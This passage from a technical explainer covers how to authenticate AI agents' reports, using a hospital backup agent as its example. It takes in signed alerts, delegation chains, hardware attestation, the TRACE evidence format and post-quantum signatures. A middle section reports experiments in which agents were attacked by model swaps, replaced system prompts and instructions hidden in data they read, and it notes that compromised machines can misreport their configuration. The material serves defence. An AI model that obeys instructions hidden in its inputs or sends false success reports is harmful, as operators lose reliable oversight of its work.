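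Neither measure fully deals with backdating. Suppose a thief copies a hospital's signing key, which is valid for a year, on Tuesday morning, and the hospital revokes it at 09:00. At noon the thief signs a report that reads "Monday, 04:52, all eleven databases backed up." The signature is mathematically valid and the date is earlier than the theft, so the hospital will accept the forgery if it trusts everything dated before Tuesday. Rejecting everything signed with that key would mean losing months of genuine audit records.

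Short-lived keys limit how far a thief can backdate a report. If the signer makes a new key every hour and destroys the old one, a thief gets only the current key and can backdate a report by an hour at most, because the key's certificate was not valid before then. A thief with the SPIRE server's key could still issue a certificate with earlier dates.

But short certificate lifetimes make audit records harder to verify. When an inspector opens a record six months later, its certificate will have expired. She has to establish that the signer used the key while the certificate was valid, and she can't rely on a timestamp written by whoever held the key.

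She needs a time from somebody else. When a record *m* arrives, the collector can send its fingerprint H(*m*) to a timestamping service, which has its own key *sk*ₜ and returns

*s*ₜ = Sign(*sk*ₜ, (H(*m*), *time*)).

The timestamp proves that the record existed by that time. The thief can't obtain Monday's timestamp on Tuesday unless they also control the timestamping service. The hospital can then keep the records stamped before the theft and treat the later ones as doubtful. It has to store the old certificates with the records and estimate when the theft happened, and the estimate is often the hardest part. If it isn't sure, it should assume an early date.

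### Reports from subagents

An agent often starts other agents, called subagents, to do parts of its job. Suppose the backup agent starts one for each of the eleven databases, and the pharmacy subagent runs into the full disk. If the alert names only the parent, the administrator can't tell which subagent sent it or stop only that one. If it names only the subagent, she won't recognize the name, because the subagent was created just ninety seconds ago.

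The alert should therefore name both agents and the original authority, as in "pharmacy subagent, started by tonight's backup agent, under the database team's standing order". Sharif calls this ordered list a delegation chain and starts it with the person or organisation the agents act for.

A subagent could write any parent's name in its report, so the parent has to confirm the relationship. Through its signer, the parent P signs a statement about the subagent C:

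*d* = Sign(*sk*_P, (name of C, *pk*_C, task, expiry)).

The subagent's signer then signs the alert *m* as *s* = Sign(*sk*_C, *m*) and attaches *d*. The collector checks *d* with the parent's public key and checks *s* with the subagent's public key, which *d* contains. It also checks that *d* hasn't expired and that the alert concerns the assigned task. If the pharmacy subagent reports on the radiology database, the collector should reject the report even though both signatures are valid.

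Otsuka and colleagues add that each delegation should narrow the permitted actions. Even if the parent has access to all eleven databases, the pharmacy subagent should have access to only one.

OAuth can already record such a chain of delegations. A JSON Web Token, a common format for signed tokens, can contain an "act" field that names the party now acting, and a further "act" field nested inside it can name the previous party. The service that issued the token signs the whole chain, so a verifier has to trust that service about every step. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard in use for checking chains of several delegations and consider this the central gap in holding agents accountable.

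When a parent agent summarises its subagents' reports and signs "all eleven succeeded", the signature proves only that the parent made that statement. If the parent misread one of the reports, the administrator needs the subagent's own signed report to find the mistake, so the parent should attach the signed reports or the collector should keep them.

### NIST's work on agent identity

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidelines many organisations outside government also follow, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper proposed a practical demonstration of how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST (2026) asked for comments by 2 April on subjects that included identification, auditing and non-repudiation, which means preventing senders from denying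 that they sent a message.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that more than 600 responses arrived. In August, Fisher (2026) opened a series of NIST posts on the subject with *Back to the Future*. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese news article about the post, it warns that when agents use a person's credentials, it is hard to tell who acted. The post also warns that people who face constant approval requests may start to approve them by reflex. Reflexive approvals weaken non-repudiation too, because a recorded approval no longer shows that anyone made a decision. In September, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse.

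The second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October with ten principles. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter should show what it did. These principles would rule out the hospital's shared key and its backup agent's permission to delete logs.

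NIST's principles are not yet instructions an engineer could follow. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and it plans demonstrations and a detailed practice guide. By mid-November, NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, had a summary of the comments and a collection of resources, and NIST was inviting feedback on a rolling basis. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.

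### The objection that identity stops at the container

Critics object that these schemes identify the wrong thing. Sharif writes that "OAuth authenticates the container", not the software inside it that makes the decisions. Otsuka and colleagues say the same of workload identity, and Ramil and colleagues point out that SPIFFE doesn't check which model is running. If the hospital's vendor quietly replaced the model with a cheaper one, the backup agent's certificate would stay the same and its reports would still pass verification.

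Nguyen and Husain tested this in a simulation of organisations whose agents exchange requests. They ran 14 kinds of attack on agents built with five models, usually with 75 trials each, and added their defences one at a time. For three of these attacks, the table shows the share of trials in which the attack failed.

| Attack | No defence | Identity and certificate checks | Configuration check added |
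|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the model | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces the system prompt | 27% | 27% (inferred, not measured) | 100% |
| Someone hides instructions in data the agent reads | 51% | 52% | 52% |

The objection is right about certificates, which made no difference to any of these attacks. The configuration check compared the running model, one of the agent's tools and a fingerprint of the system prompt with approved versions, and it stopped both kinds of replacement. It did not stop hidden instructions, because the approved model was still following the approved prompt when it read them. Whether those attacks succeeded depended on the model. Two of the five models never resisted, and another resisted 93% of the time. All five were small or old by late 2026, so the 52% is weak evidence about the best current models.

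The two scores of 100% also call for some caution. The check ran inside the same program as the agents, so it always received correct information about the model and the prompt. The scores show that the comparison works when its input is correct. Every model-swap trial also used the same replacement model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Ramil and colleagues propose also comparing an agent's performance over time with a stored profile, so that its behaviour would reveal if the model had been swapped. They support this with proofs that rest on stated assumptions. In practice, the profile would have to allow for ordinary variation, since even an unchanged model gives different answers to the same input. A replacement that does the job equally well might also go undetected.

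The certificate still helps the hospital. It stops the outsider from forging a success report, and if the backup agent sends false reports, the administrator can see which process sent them and revoke its certificate without cutting off the email and ordering agents. But she can't infer from the certificate that the approved model wrote the report, or that nobody had manipulated the text the model read.

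A configuration check can confirm which model an agent is running only if the information about the model is reliable. In the software that Nguyen and Husain released for real use, that information comes from the machine running the agent. They acknowledge that a compromised machine could report the approved model and prompt while running others, and that their checks can't detect this.

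## Hardware evidence of which software holds the key

A compromised machine can misreport its software because that software writes the report. SPIRE has a similar weakness because its helper relies on the operating system to identify the program requesting an identity. An intruder who controls the operating system can make it identify their own program as the approved backup agent, and that program then gets a genuine key and certificate for "backup/nightly". The certificate lets the hospital check that the sender used the right key, but not which software used it.

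Remote attestation closes part of this gap by having hardware record which software a machine started and sign that record. The hardware may be a separate security chip or a trusted execution environment (TEE), a feature of some processors that shields a program's memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. Vendors sell this protection as "confidential computing".

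### Who checks whom

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the IETF's general architecture for remote attestation. A machine called the attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier checks that evidence, and the relying party uses the result to make a decision. At the hospital, the attester is the server that runs the backup agent's runtime and signer, and the verifier is a program run by the security team. The relying party is the collector, which decides whether to accept signals signed with a particular key.

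The verifier also needs information from the chip's maker and the software's developer. The maker vouches for the chip, usually with a certificate for a key inside it. The developer supplies reference values, which are the fingerprints that approved versions of the software should have.

The collector could forward the evidence to the verifier each time it meets a new key. Birkholz and colleagues compare this to an employer's background check. In their alternative, the passport model, the attester gets a signed verdict in advance and presents it to the collector. The passport model suits the hospital better, because the collector can still accept the 02:14 alert if the verifier is down. However, the verdict may be out of date by then, so it should expire after an hour or so.

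### From measurement to trusted key

Measuring a program means computing its fingerprint before it starts. On a typical server, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the program that starts next. The bootloader measures the core of the operating system, which can then measure the runtime and the signer. Each program is measured before it runs because it could otherwise tamper with its own result. Nothing measures the read-only code, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer for that code's integrity.

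*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how AMD's SEV-SNP provides evidence of the software a virtual machine started with. A small separate processor inside the chip signs a report that contains a fingerprint of the virtual machine's initial memory and the version of the chip's firmware. If the initial memory holds only start-up code, that code has to fingerprint whatever it loads next.

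Suppose the hospital's runtime and signer start in such a virtual machine at 01:00. The signer creates a new key pair, *sk* and *pk*, and keeps *sk* in the protected memory. The verifier sends a nonce *n*. The signer then asks the chip for a report and gives it the fingerprint H(*n*, *pk*) to include. The resulting evidence is

*e* = Sign(*sk*_chip, (*M*, *v*, H(*n*, *pk*))).

The signer sends *e* and *pk* to the verifier, which makes four checks:

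1. The chip's certificate leads back to AMD.
2. *M* matches an approved value.
3. *v* is recent enough.
4. H(*n*, *pk*), computed again from the verifier's own nonce and the key it received, matches the value in the report.

If all four succeed, the verifier signs a short-lived statement that *pk* belongs to approved software. Until that statement expires, the collector can accept every heartbeat signed with *sk* without new evidence from the chip.

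The fourth check binds the key to the software. Without it, an intruder could pass on a genuine report from a clean machine with their own key. The check requires the report to contain the key being presented, and only software inside the virtual machine can request such a report. The approved signer requests reports only for keys it has just made.

But if the agent runs its scripts in the same virtual machine, a script might request a report for an intruder's key, and that report would contain the approved *M*. So the hospital should run any scripts the model writes in a separate virtual machine. If the signer also has its own virtual machine, the runtime needs separate evidence, which the signer should check before signing anything.

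The nonce proves only that the signature is fresh. Birkholz and colleagues caution that the signed values may be much older, and that the machine's state may change immediately afterwards. They also note that many TEEs have no clock inside the protected area. Without one, someone who controls the rest of the machine could make the signer backdate its reports, so the collector should also record when each report arrives.

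### What to measure in the backup agent

A measurement is useful only if someone can specify the correct value in advance. That is possible for only some parts of the hospital's agent.

| Part | How often it changes | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, operating system, signer and runtime | With each update | Measure at start |
| Policy file listing the tools and databases the agent may use | When the database team changes its rules | Hash when the runtime loads it |
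| System prompt | Rarely, apart from details such as the date | Hash the fixed part |
| Model weights | When the hospital changes models | Hash when loading, if the hospital runs the model itself |
| The agent's memory, the logs and emails it reads, and the scripts it writes | Constantly | Keep a record, since no approved value exists |

The approved list needs upkeep even for the stable parts. If the vendor installs a security patch and nobody adds its fingerprint to the list, the verifier will reject the genuine agent. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, refers to publicly available software that computes the expected measurement before a virtual machine starts. The vendor could use it to compute the new measurement and deliver it with the patch.

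If the vendor compresses the model to save memory, the fingerprint of its weights no longer matches, even if the model's answers barely change. The hospital has to test and approve the compressed version separately.

Large models also usually run on graphics processors, which the main processor's report may not cover. Birkholz and colleagues describe composite devices in which each part produces its own evidence and a lead attester combines it. The hospital would need evidence from both processors and proof that they belong to the same running system.

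A harder problem is that *M* describes the virtual machine only at launch. If an intruder later exploits a flaw in the runtime, the software in memory changes but *M* stays the same. Asking again with a new nonce only produces a fresh signature on the old measurement. *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* (MITRE, 2026), a draft from a US non-profit research organisation, describes attestation at launch as well established but continuous attestation as "largely undefined". It separates evidence about the hardware platform, the software image and the running state. The running state includes both the operating system's kernel and the programs running on it.

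The check that Nguyen and Husain tested also ran only when a request first arrived, not when the request reached later agents. For now, the hospital can restart the backup agent from a clean, measured image every night. This removes changes that an intruder made only in memory, though the intruder may be able to use the same flaw again.

### TRACE

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a specification for recording this kind of evidence about AI agents in a standard format. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing products, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. OPAQUE introduced it in June 2026. On 25 August, the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it would provide neutral governance for the specification.

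The *TRACE v0.1* page on PyPI, the public catalogue of Python software, gives an example record for a payments agent. The record draws on several standards and uses the Entity Attestation Token format, which builds on the architecture in *RFC 9334*.

| Part of the record | Content | Related standard |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The agent's SPIFFE ID | SPIFFE |
| Model | Provider, name, version and a fingerprint of the weights | AIBOM, an inventory of a model's components |
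| Runtime | The type of TEE and the measurement | The Entity Attestation Token |
| Policy | A fingerprint of the policy and whether the system enforces it | None listed |
| Data class | "Confidential" | None listed |
| Tool transcript | A fingerprint of the tool calls and their number | Model Context Protocol and A2A |
| Build | How and with what tool someone built the software | SLSA, a framework for software supply chains |
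| Appraisal | The verifier's verdict | EAR, based on an IETF draft |
| Transparency | The address of an entry in a public log | SCITT, an architecture for such logs |
| Key | A public key for the record | None listed |

According to the project's page, anyone can verify each field independently without contacting the issuer. The hardware can measure the software it starts, but it can't detect whether data is confidential or count the agent's tool calls. The runtime has to supply those fields, so a reader who relies on them must trust the runtime's code as well as the chip.

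The record contains only a fingerprint of the tool transcript, so an inspector would need to get the transcript elsewhere. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for signed records of messages, tool calls and reasoning traces that can also serve as evidence under *RFC 9334*.

Infosecurity Magazine quotes OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, as saying that if TRACE were generally adopted, people could control what agents are allowed to do and "prove what they actually did". But Mboizi (2026) writes in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that the evidence can show that a workload ran under recorded conditions, but not that its decisions were correct, safe or lawful. A false closing report from the hospital's approved agent could still come with a valid TRACE record.

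The companies behind TRACE have a commercial interest in its success. OPAQUE sells confidential computing, and AMD and Intel make the processors. The Linux Foundation's announcement reports nearly 135,000 downloads within ten weeks, but download counts include automated installations and don't show how many organisations use the software. Neither the announcement nor the two press articles cite an independent security review. The project's page still labels version 0.1 a developer preview that may change before version 1.0.

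It is also unclear who will do the technical work. The announcement originally named the Coalition for Secure AI as host, but the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of the coalition from their statements, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

### Models behind a remote API

The example record on PyPI names Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model that Anthropic hosts, and includes a fingerprint of its weights. A customer of a hosted model never receives the weights and can't compute that fingerprint, so it has to come from the provider.

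If the hospital's agent uses a remote model, attestation of the hospital's own server can show that the approved runtime was running. If that runtime also records its requests, the hospital can show which provider it contacted, which model it requested and what reply it received. But the provider supplies the model name in the reply, so this evidence wouldn't reveal a switch to a smaller model. A model card, which is a developer's description of a model, doesn't solve this. Otsuka and colleagues found that it gives no cryptographic guarantee about which model is deployed.

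Stronger evidence has to come from the machines that run the model. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a developer prove to remote users that a particular guardrail, a program that enforces safety rules, ran before the agent responded. The developer runs the agent and the guardrail in a trusted execution environment (TEE), and users can check the signed evidence offline. In tests with OpenClaw agents, the system added a modest delay and made tampering detectable in simulated attacks. Jin and colleagues warn that developers shouldn't advertise this evidence as proof of safety.

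The guardrail is open source, so users can inspect the code that the evidence refers to. A model provider could attest to its weights in a similar way, but the hospital couldn't inspect them if they were secret. The fingerprint would show that the provider used the same weights tonight as last night. To learn more, the hospital would need an evaluator it trusts to have tested the weights that match that fingerprint.

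The provider could also let the hospital run the model without revealing the weights. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that sends a customer an encrypted model and releases the decryption key only after the customer's device passes attestation. They present this as a way to protect the manufacturer's intellectual property, but it would also let the hospital's own TEE measure the weights.

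### Attacks on the hardware and trust in its maker

Anyone who obtains a chip's attestation key can sign a report containing any measurement they choose. The public attacks since 2025 differ mainly in the access they require.

Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, describes two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM. Both require physical access to the server, where the attacker places a device costing between $50 and $1,000 on the connection between the processor and its memory. They affected servers with older DDR4 memory, and a third attack, TEE.fail, extended the method to DDR5. According to The Hacker News (2025), the TEE.fail researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 and in some cases extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines. SecurityWeek reports that stolen keys could also undermine the confidential computing features of Nvidia's graphics processors.

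The chip makers don't claim to protect against this kind of attack. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for the same reason.

Some attacks don't require physical access. In May 2026, Shen and Qin showed that an attacker who fully controls the host machine's software could forge valid reports for any firmware version on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. The hospital shouldn't rely solely on evidence from those processors, even if the report lists the latest firmware.

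A locked server room does not protect the hospital from the physical attacks if its verifier accepts evidence from any genuine chip. An attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to sign false evidence about the backup agent. Birkholz and colleagues explain that a verifier can instead trust only specific devices, such as those on the organisation's own premises. The hospital should therefore keep a list of its own chips and reject evidence from all others. This is harder with rented cloud servers, because the provider may move the agent between machines and its technicians have physical access to all of them.

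Even with such a list, the hospital has to trust the chip's maker. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers can forge evidence if someone compromises the factory process that installs attestation keys. A dishonest maker could also certify a key that isn't in a protected chip. Customers can do little to check for themselves. For example, Shen and Qin found no public documentation of how AMD protects the secret from which its processors derive their attestation keys.

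## Signing and verifying a single report

The collector can use a certificate to check whose key it has, and attestation to check which software holds that key. But a signature protects only the data it covers. If the hospital's signer signed only the words "backup failed, disk full", an attacker could resend them next month or pass them off as a report about another database, and the signature would still be valid.

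### The fields of a signed alert

At 02:14:07, the runtime passes the agent's message about the pharmacy database to the signer. The signer writes the alert in JSON, a common text format that stores data as names and values, and signs all eight of these fields:

| Field | Value in the 02:14 alert | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | backup/nightly, run 311 | The administrator doesn't know which process to stop |
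| Recipient | The hospital's main collector | An attacker can redirect a message meant for another system |
| Type | Alert | An attacker can pass off an old audit entry as a current report |
| Task | Tonight's backup of the pharmacy database | The administrator may check the wrong database |
| Time | 02:14:07 | An old message looks current |
| Sequence number | 149 | The collector can't recognise a second copy |
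| Content | "Backup failed, disk full" | The administrator has nothing to act on |
| Key identifier | K-0147 | The collector has to try every key it knows |

The sequence number is 149 because the agent has sent 148 heartbeats since 01:00, one every 30 seconds, and this is its first alert. Audit records have their own numbering.

The recipient field is easy to leave out of a report. Suppose that during a vendor's test, the agent correctly reports to a test collector that it has backed up all eleven test databases. If the signer uses the same key for tests and real work, an attacker can forward that report to the main collector a minute later. The signature is genuine, the time is current, and the main collector has never seen the sequence number, but the recipient field shows that the report was meant for another system.

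Several individual internet drafts from August 2026 define signed records for agents. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) specifies a record of one action, including its details, its time and whether it succeeded. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) specifies a record of whether a policy allowed an agent to use a tool. Neither format requires the record to name a recipient, which suits records that any inspector may read later but would be a weakness in an alert. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) describes messages in the other direction, from a person who approves an agent's action in advance. The approver signs the action together with the intended audience, a nonce and a validity period.

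A format also has to make clear which fields the signature covers. Sahu allows extra fields that older software can ignore, but the signature doesn't cover them. If the hospital added "urgency: high" as an extra field, a relay could change it to "low" and the alert would still pass verification.

### Why the same data must give the same bytes

A signature covers a sequence of bytes, and JSON allows many ways of writing the same data. These two lines have the same meaning to a program that reads JSON:

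```
{"type": "alert", "seq": 149}
{"seq":149,"type":"alert"}
```

The two lines have different bytes, so a signature made for one won't verify on the other. If the signer sends the first version, and a relay stores it in a database and forwards it as the second, the collector will reject a genuine alert.

The internet standard RFC 8785, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, prevents this by defining a single way to write any given data. It removes the spaces between elements, sorts the field names, and fixes the spelling of numbers and special characters. For example, 149.0 and 1.49e2 both become 149. If *C*(*m*) is the alert *m* written in this canonical form, the signer computes

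*s* = Sign(*sk*, *C*(*m*)).

The collector reads the alert it received, works out *C*(*m*) for itself and runs Verify(*pk*, *C*(*m*), *s*).

Signer and collector must still agree on what counts as the same data. A missing field and an empty field (written "null" in JSON) give different bytes even in canonical form, so Farley requires the first record in a series to leave out the field that links to a previous record. Sahu's rules differ slightly from those of RFC 8785. They put the main fields in a fixed order and sort the names inside them another way, which changes the order only for some names that contain rare characters such as emoji. Sahu also recommends avoiding decimal fractions, because programs round and print them differently. The hospital could report a disk as 995 thousandths full instead of 99.5%.

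An attacker can also exploit duplicate field names in JSON. Suppose someone who controls a relay inserts a second content field, "Backup succeeded", before the real one, "Backup failed". If the collector keeps only the last of two fields with the same name, as many programs do, it will rebuild the original bytes and find the signature valid. If the dashboard then reads the same text with software that keeps the first field, it will display "Backup succeeded" as a verified message. RFC 8785 doesn't permit duplicate names, and the collector should reject any message that contains them. It should also pass on the data it has verified rather than the text it received.

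The sender can also avoid canonicalisation by signing the exact bytes it transmits. JSON Web Signature, an older internet standard, encodes those bytes as a string of letters and digits that relays are unlikely to reformat. The encoding makes the content a third longer, and people can't read it without decoding it.

### Seven checks in order

When the alert arrives, the collector goes through seven checks:

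1. **Known key.** The key identifier is on the collector's own list of trusted keys.
2. **Not revoked.** Nobody has revoked the key, and its certificate covers the time stated in the message.
3. **Valid signature.** The signature matches the canonical form of the message.
4. **Permitted sender.** The key belongs to the named sender, and that sender may send this type of message about this task.
5. **Right recipient.** The message names this collector.
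6. **Time within the window.** The message is, say, no more than five minutes old and no more than one minute in the future.
7. **Unused sequence number.** The collector has not already accepted this number from this run. If the message passes, the collector records the number as used.

A verifier still needs the first check when a message includes its own public key, as Sahu's records do, because anyone can make a key pair, sign a false report and attach the matching public key. Sahu warns that a verifier that doesn't compare the key with one it obtained elsewhere establishes only that an adversary "is internally consistent".

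The collector should also look up the signature method in its own list rather than rely on the one named in the report. In 2015 Tim McLean showed that several programs for checking JSON Web Tokens would accept an unsigned token if the token gave its signature method as "none".

The collector checks the sequence number last because it should not record anything from an unverified message. If it recorded the number first, an outsider could send forged messages numbered 150 to 10,000, and the collector would reject the agent's genuine ones as duplicates. The collector also has to check and record the number in a single step. Otherwise, if two copies of a message arrive at the same instant, two parts of the program may each find the number unused and accept a copy.

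Messages can arrive out of order, so the collector shouldn't reject every number lower than the last one. It can instead record the highest number so far and which of the numbers just below it have arrived. If the signer restarts and loses count, it needs a new run number, or its new messages will look like replays.

A verifier can also fail by not checking anything. PQSafe's *The stub is gone* (2026) reports that the company's service for verifying signed mandates accepted any signature, even an empty string, for six weeks. The developers had put in a placeholder while they built the other parts. Genuine messages still pass such a verifier, so the hospital also has to test its collector with messages that should fail.

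### Five messages put through the checks

| Message | What happens | First check it fails | What the collector does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Alert 149 arrives at 02:14:08 | None | Accepts it and notifies the administrator |
| Altered | A relay changes "failed, disk full" to "succeeded" | Valid signature | Rejects it and reports the failed check |
| Replayed | An attacker sends alert 149 again at 02:16 | Unused sequence number | Rejects it as a duplicate |
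| Sent by another agent | The email agent signs an alert in the backup agent's name with its own key | Permitted sender | Rejects it and reports which key signed it |
| Delayed by an outage | The network fails at 02:12, and alert 149 arrives at 02:41 | Time within the window | Marks it as late, makes the last check and notifies the administrator |

If the collector silently discarded the altered message, an attacker could suppress an alert by changing one character. The administrator should therefore learn that a message about the pharmacy backup arrived and failed verification, even though she can't rely on its content. Sahu's similar rule for logs requires a verifier to report an unreadable or unsigned line rather than skip it.

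The duplicate needs less attention. A signer that gets no confirmation will send the alert again, so a second copy may only mean that the confirmation got lost. The collector can count duplicates and warn the administrator if there are unusually many.

The email agent's message has a valid signature from a key that the collector knows, so a collector that stopped after the third check would accept it. One compromised agent could then send reports in the name of any other agent.

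The collector shouldn't always reject a report that fails the time check. The delayed alert, for example, is genuine, the collector has not seen number 149 before, and the administrator can still rescue the backup at 02:41. A late heartbeat shows only that the agent was running half an hour ago, so the collector should store it but not count it as a sign that the agent is running now. An attacker who holds back an alert for 27 minutes produces the same result as an outage, so the screen should mark the alert "late" in either case.

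### When an encrypted connection is enough

TLS is enough if the signer connects directly to the collector, both present certificates, and nobody will need to prove afterwards what the agent sent. Heartbeats on a small network may meet these conditions.

In larger systems, messages usually pass through other programs. A log forwarder gathers them from many machines, a queue holds them until the collector is ready, and a load balancer may decrypt them before distributing them. Even with TLS, each of these programs can read and change the alert. The collector connects to the queue, so it checks the queue's certificate, not the backup agent's. A signature on the message remains valid through all these steps.

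TLS also leaves the collector with only plain text once the connection closes, so an inspector who opens the report six months later can't check where it came from.

The Model Context Protocol leaves authentication and encryption optional or up to whoever implements it, according to Yoon, Kim and Seo (2025). They propose an extension, CA-MCPQ, that makes both mandatory and numbers the messages in a session to prevent replays. This protects messages during the session, but an agent's report still needs its own signature if a server later forwards it to someone outside the session.

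The hospital should still use TLS, because a signature doesn't hide the report's contents. Every relay could read that the pharmacy's disk is full. Sahu advises keeping sensitive content out of signed records and storing identifiers, counts or fingerprints instead, because organisations keep these records for a long time and pass them to auditors.

### When a shared key is enough

A message authentication code can also be verified after a report passes through relays, as long as the relays don't have the key. It is shorter than a signature and quicker to compute, but each agent still needs its own key. It is enough for heartbeats because only the collector needs to verify them, and nobody is likely to dispute one a year later.

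Suppose the closing report from the vendor's agent says that all eleven backups succeeded, but the pharmacy's backup turns out to be empty. The hospital demands compensation, and the vendor replies that its agent never sent the report. If the report carries only a message authentication code, the hospital can't refute this, because its own collector also holds the key and could have created the code. If the report was instead signed with a key that only the vendor's signer held, the vendor has to claim that someone stole or misused the key.

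### The cost of 2.88 million signatures a day

An agent that sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds sends 2,880 a day, so an organisation with 1,000 such agents needs 2.88 million signatures a day, or about 33 per second. An ordinary processor can easily compute and check that many, but the space they take up depends heavily on the signature method. Ed25519 is a widely used method based on elliptic curves. ML-DSA is a newer method that NIST standardised in 2024 to withstand quantum computers, and it comes in three strengths.

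| Method | Bytes per heartbeat | Total per day |
|---|---|---|
| Message authentication code (HMAC-SHA-256) | 32 | 92 MB |
| Ed25519 | 64 | 184 MB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | 7.0 GB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 | 9.5 GB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 | 13.3 GB |

These sizes cover only the codes and signatures themselves. Sahu and Farley both write signatures as hexadecimal text, which doubles their length, so ML-DSA-44 signatures would take up nearly 14 GB a day. Sahu also includes the public key in every message, which adds only 32 bytes with Ed25519 but 1,312 with ML-DSA-44, or another 3.8 GB a day before encoding. Sending a short key identifier instead of the full key avoids this.

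Storing 7 GB a day is cheap, and the organisation can delete most heartbeats after a few weeks. Message length may cause more trouble, because some syslog relays cut off messages after 2,048 bytes and an ML-DSA-44 signature alone is longer than that.

One signature can also cover many messages, as in the signed blocks of Kelsey and colleagues. If every agent signed its heartbeats in hourly blocks of 120, the organisation would need only 24,000 ML-DSA-44 signatures a day, which would take up 58 MB, plus 92 MB for the heartbeats' fingerprints. But the collector can't wait an hour to authenticate a heartbeat, so each one could carry a message authentication code for immediate use, with the hourly signature as evidence for later. Alerts are rare enough to sign individually.

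*Merkle Tree Agent Certificates (MTAC)* (Burls, 2026) applies the same idea to agents' credentials. The issuer combines the fingerprints of a batch of credentials into one value and signs only that value, using ML-DSA-65. Each agent receives a short proof that its credential belongs to the batch.

### Which signals need protection against quantum computers

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which most of today's signatures use. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) describes current machines as too weak to crack any key in real use. Cisco's *Who goes there* lists Ed25519 as at risk because an attacker with such a computer could calculate the private key from the public key and forge signatures.

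An audit record from 2026 might still matter in 2040, for example in a lawsuit over a lost patient file, and a forger with a quantum computer could then produce one with a 2026 date. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) points out that many systems for storing evidence in fields such as clinical AI still use older signature methods like ECDSA, which is also based on elliptic curves. The hospital should therefore switch its audit records to post-quantum signatures first. It can leave heartbeats until last, because a forged heartbeat from 2026 would be useless in 2040.

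Official deadlines also favour an early start. *The Post-Quantum Transition, Protocol by Protocol* (Stevens, 2026) reports that NIST's final transition plan deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030. US agencies must use post-quantum signatures on their most important systems by the end of 2031, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends moving high-priority systems by 2031 and all others by 2035, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*.

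Cryptographers have had less time to test ML-DSA than the methods it replaces. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems ML-DSA relies on, but it beats earlier methods only at sizes far beyond those in use. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes the company as saying that for real keys it is "still dramatically slower than the methods that already exist". Independent cryptographers who reviewed the result estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking ML-DSA-44, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026). They recommend continuing the transition and using the highest security level that an application allows. For the organisation with 1,000 agents, the highest level could mean 13.3 GB of signatures a day instead of 7 GB.

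Programming mistakes are a more immediate danger, although *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026) describes ML-DSA as designed to be easy to implement safely. In *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs*, Bernstein (2026) counts at least four announced vulnerabilities in software for ML-DSA and its predecessors, two of them in an implementation that its developers had described as verified. He also shows that a programmer could bring back one of the early flaws by accident with a small change to ML-DSA software.

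The hospital can guard against both kinds of failure by signing each audit record twice, once with Ed25519 and once with ML-DSA, and requiring both signatures to be valid. A forger would then have to break both methods. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for agents' actions and a plan to move it to ML-DSA in this way. The recorder would first add an ML-DSA signature alongside the old one, then treat the ML-DSA signature as the main one, and finally drop the old one.

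Sahu also allows a second signature, in extra fields that older verifiers ignore. Newer verifiers must reject a record if those fields are incomplete. But an attacker who can forge Ed25519 signatures could remove the fields entirely, and the forged record would look like an ordinary single-signature record. The collector can prevent this by noting in its list of keys which senders always sign twice.

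Formats differ in how easily they allow such changes. Sahu requires verifiers to reject any main signature that isn't exactly 64 bytes, which rules out replacing Ed25519 with ML-DSA in that field. Farley forbids rejecting a signature for its length alone, so that its format can accommodate new methods.

### Reports that cite a source

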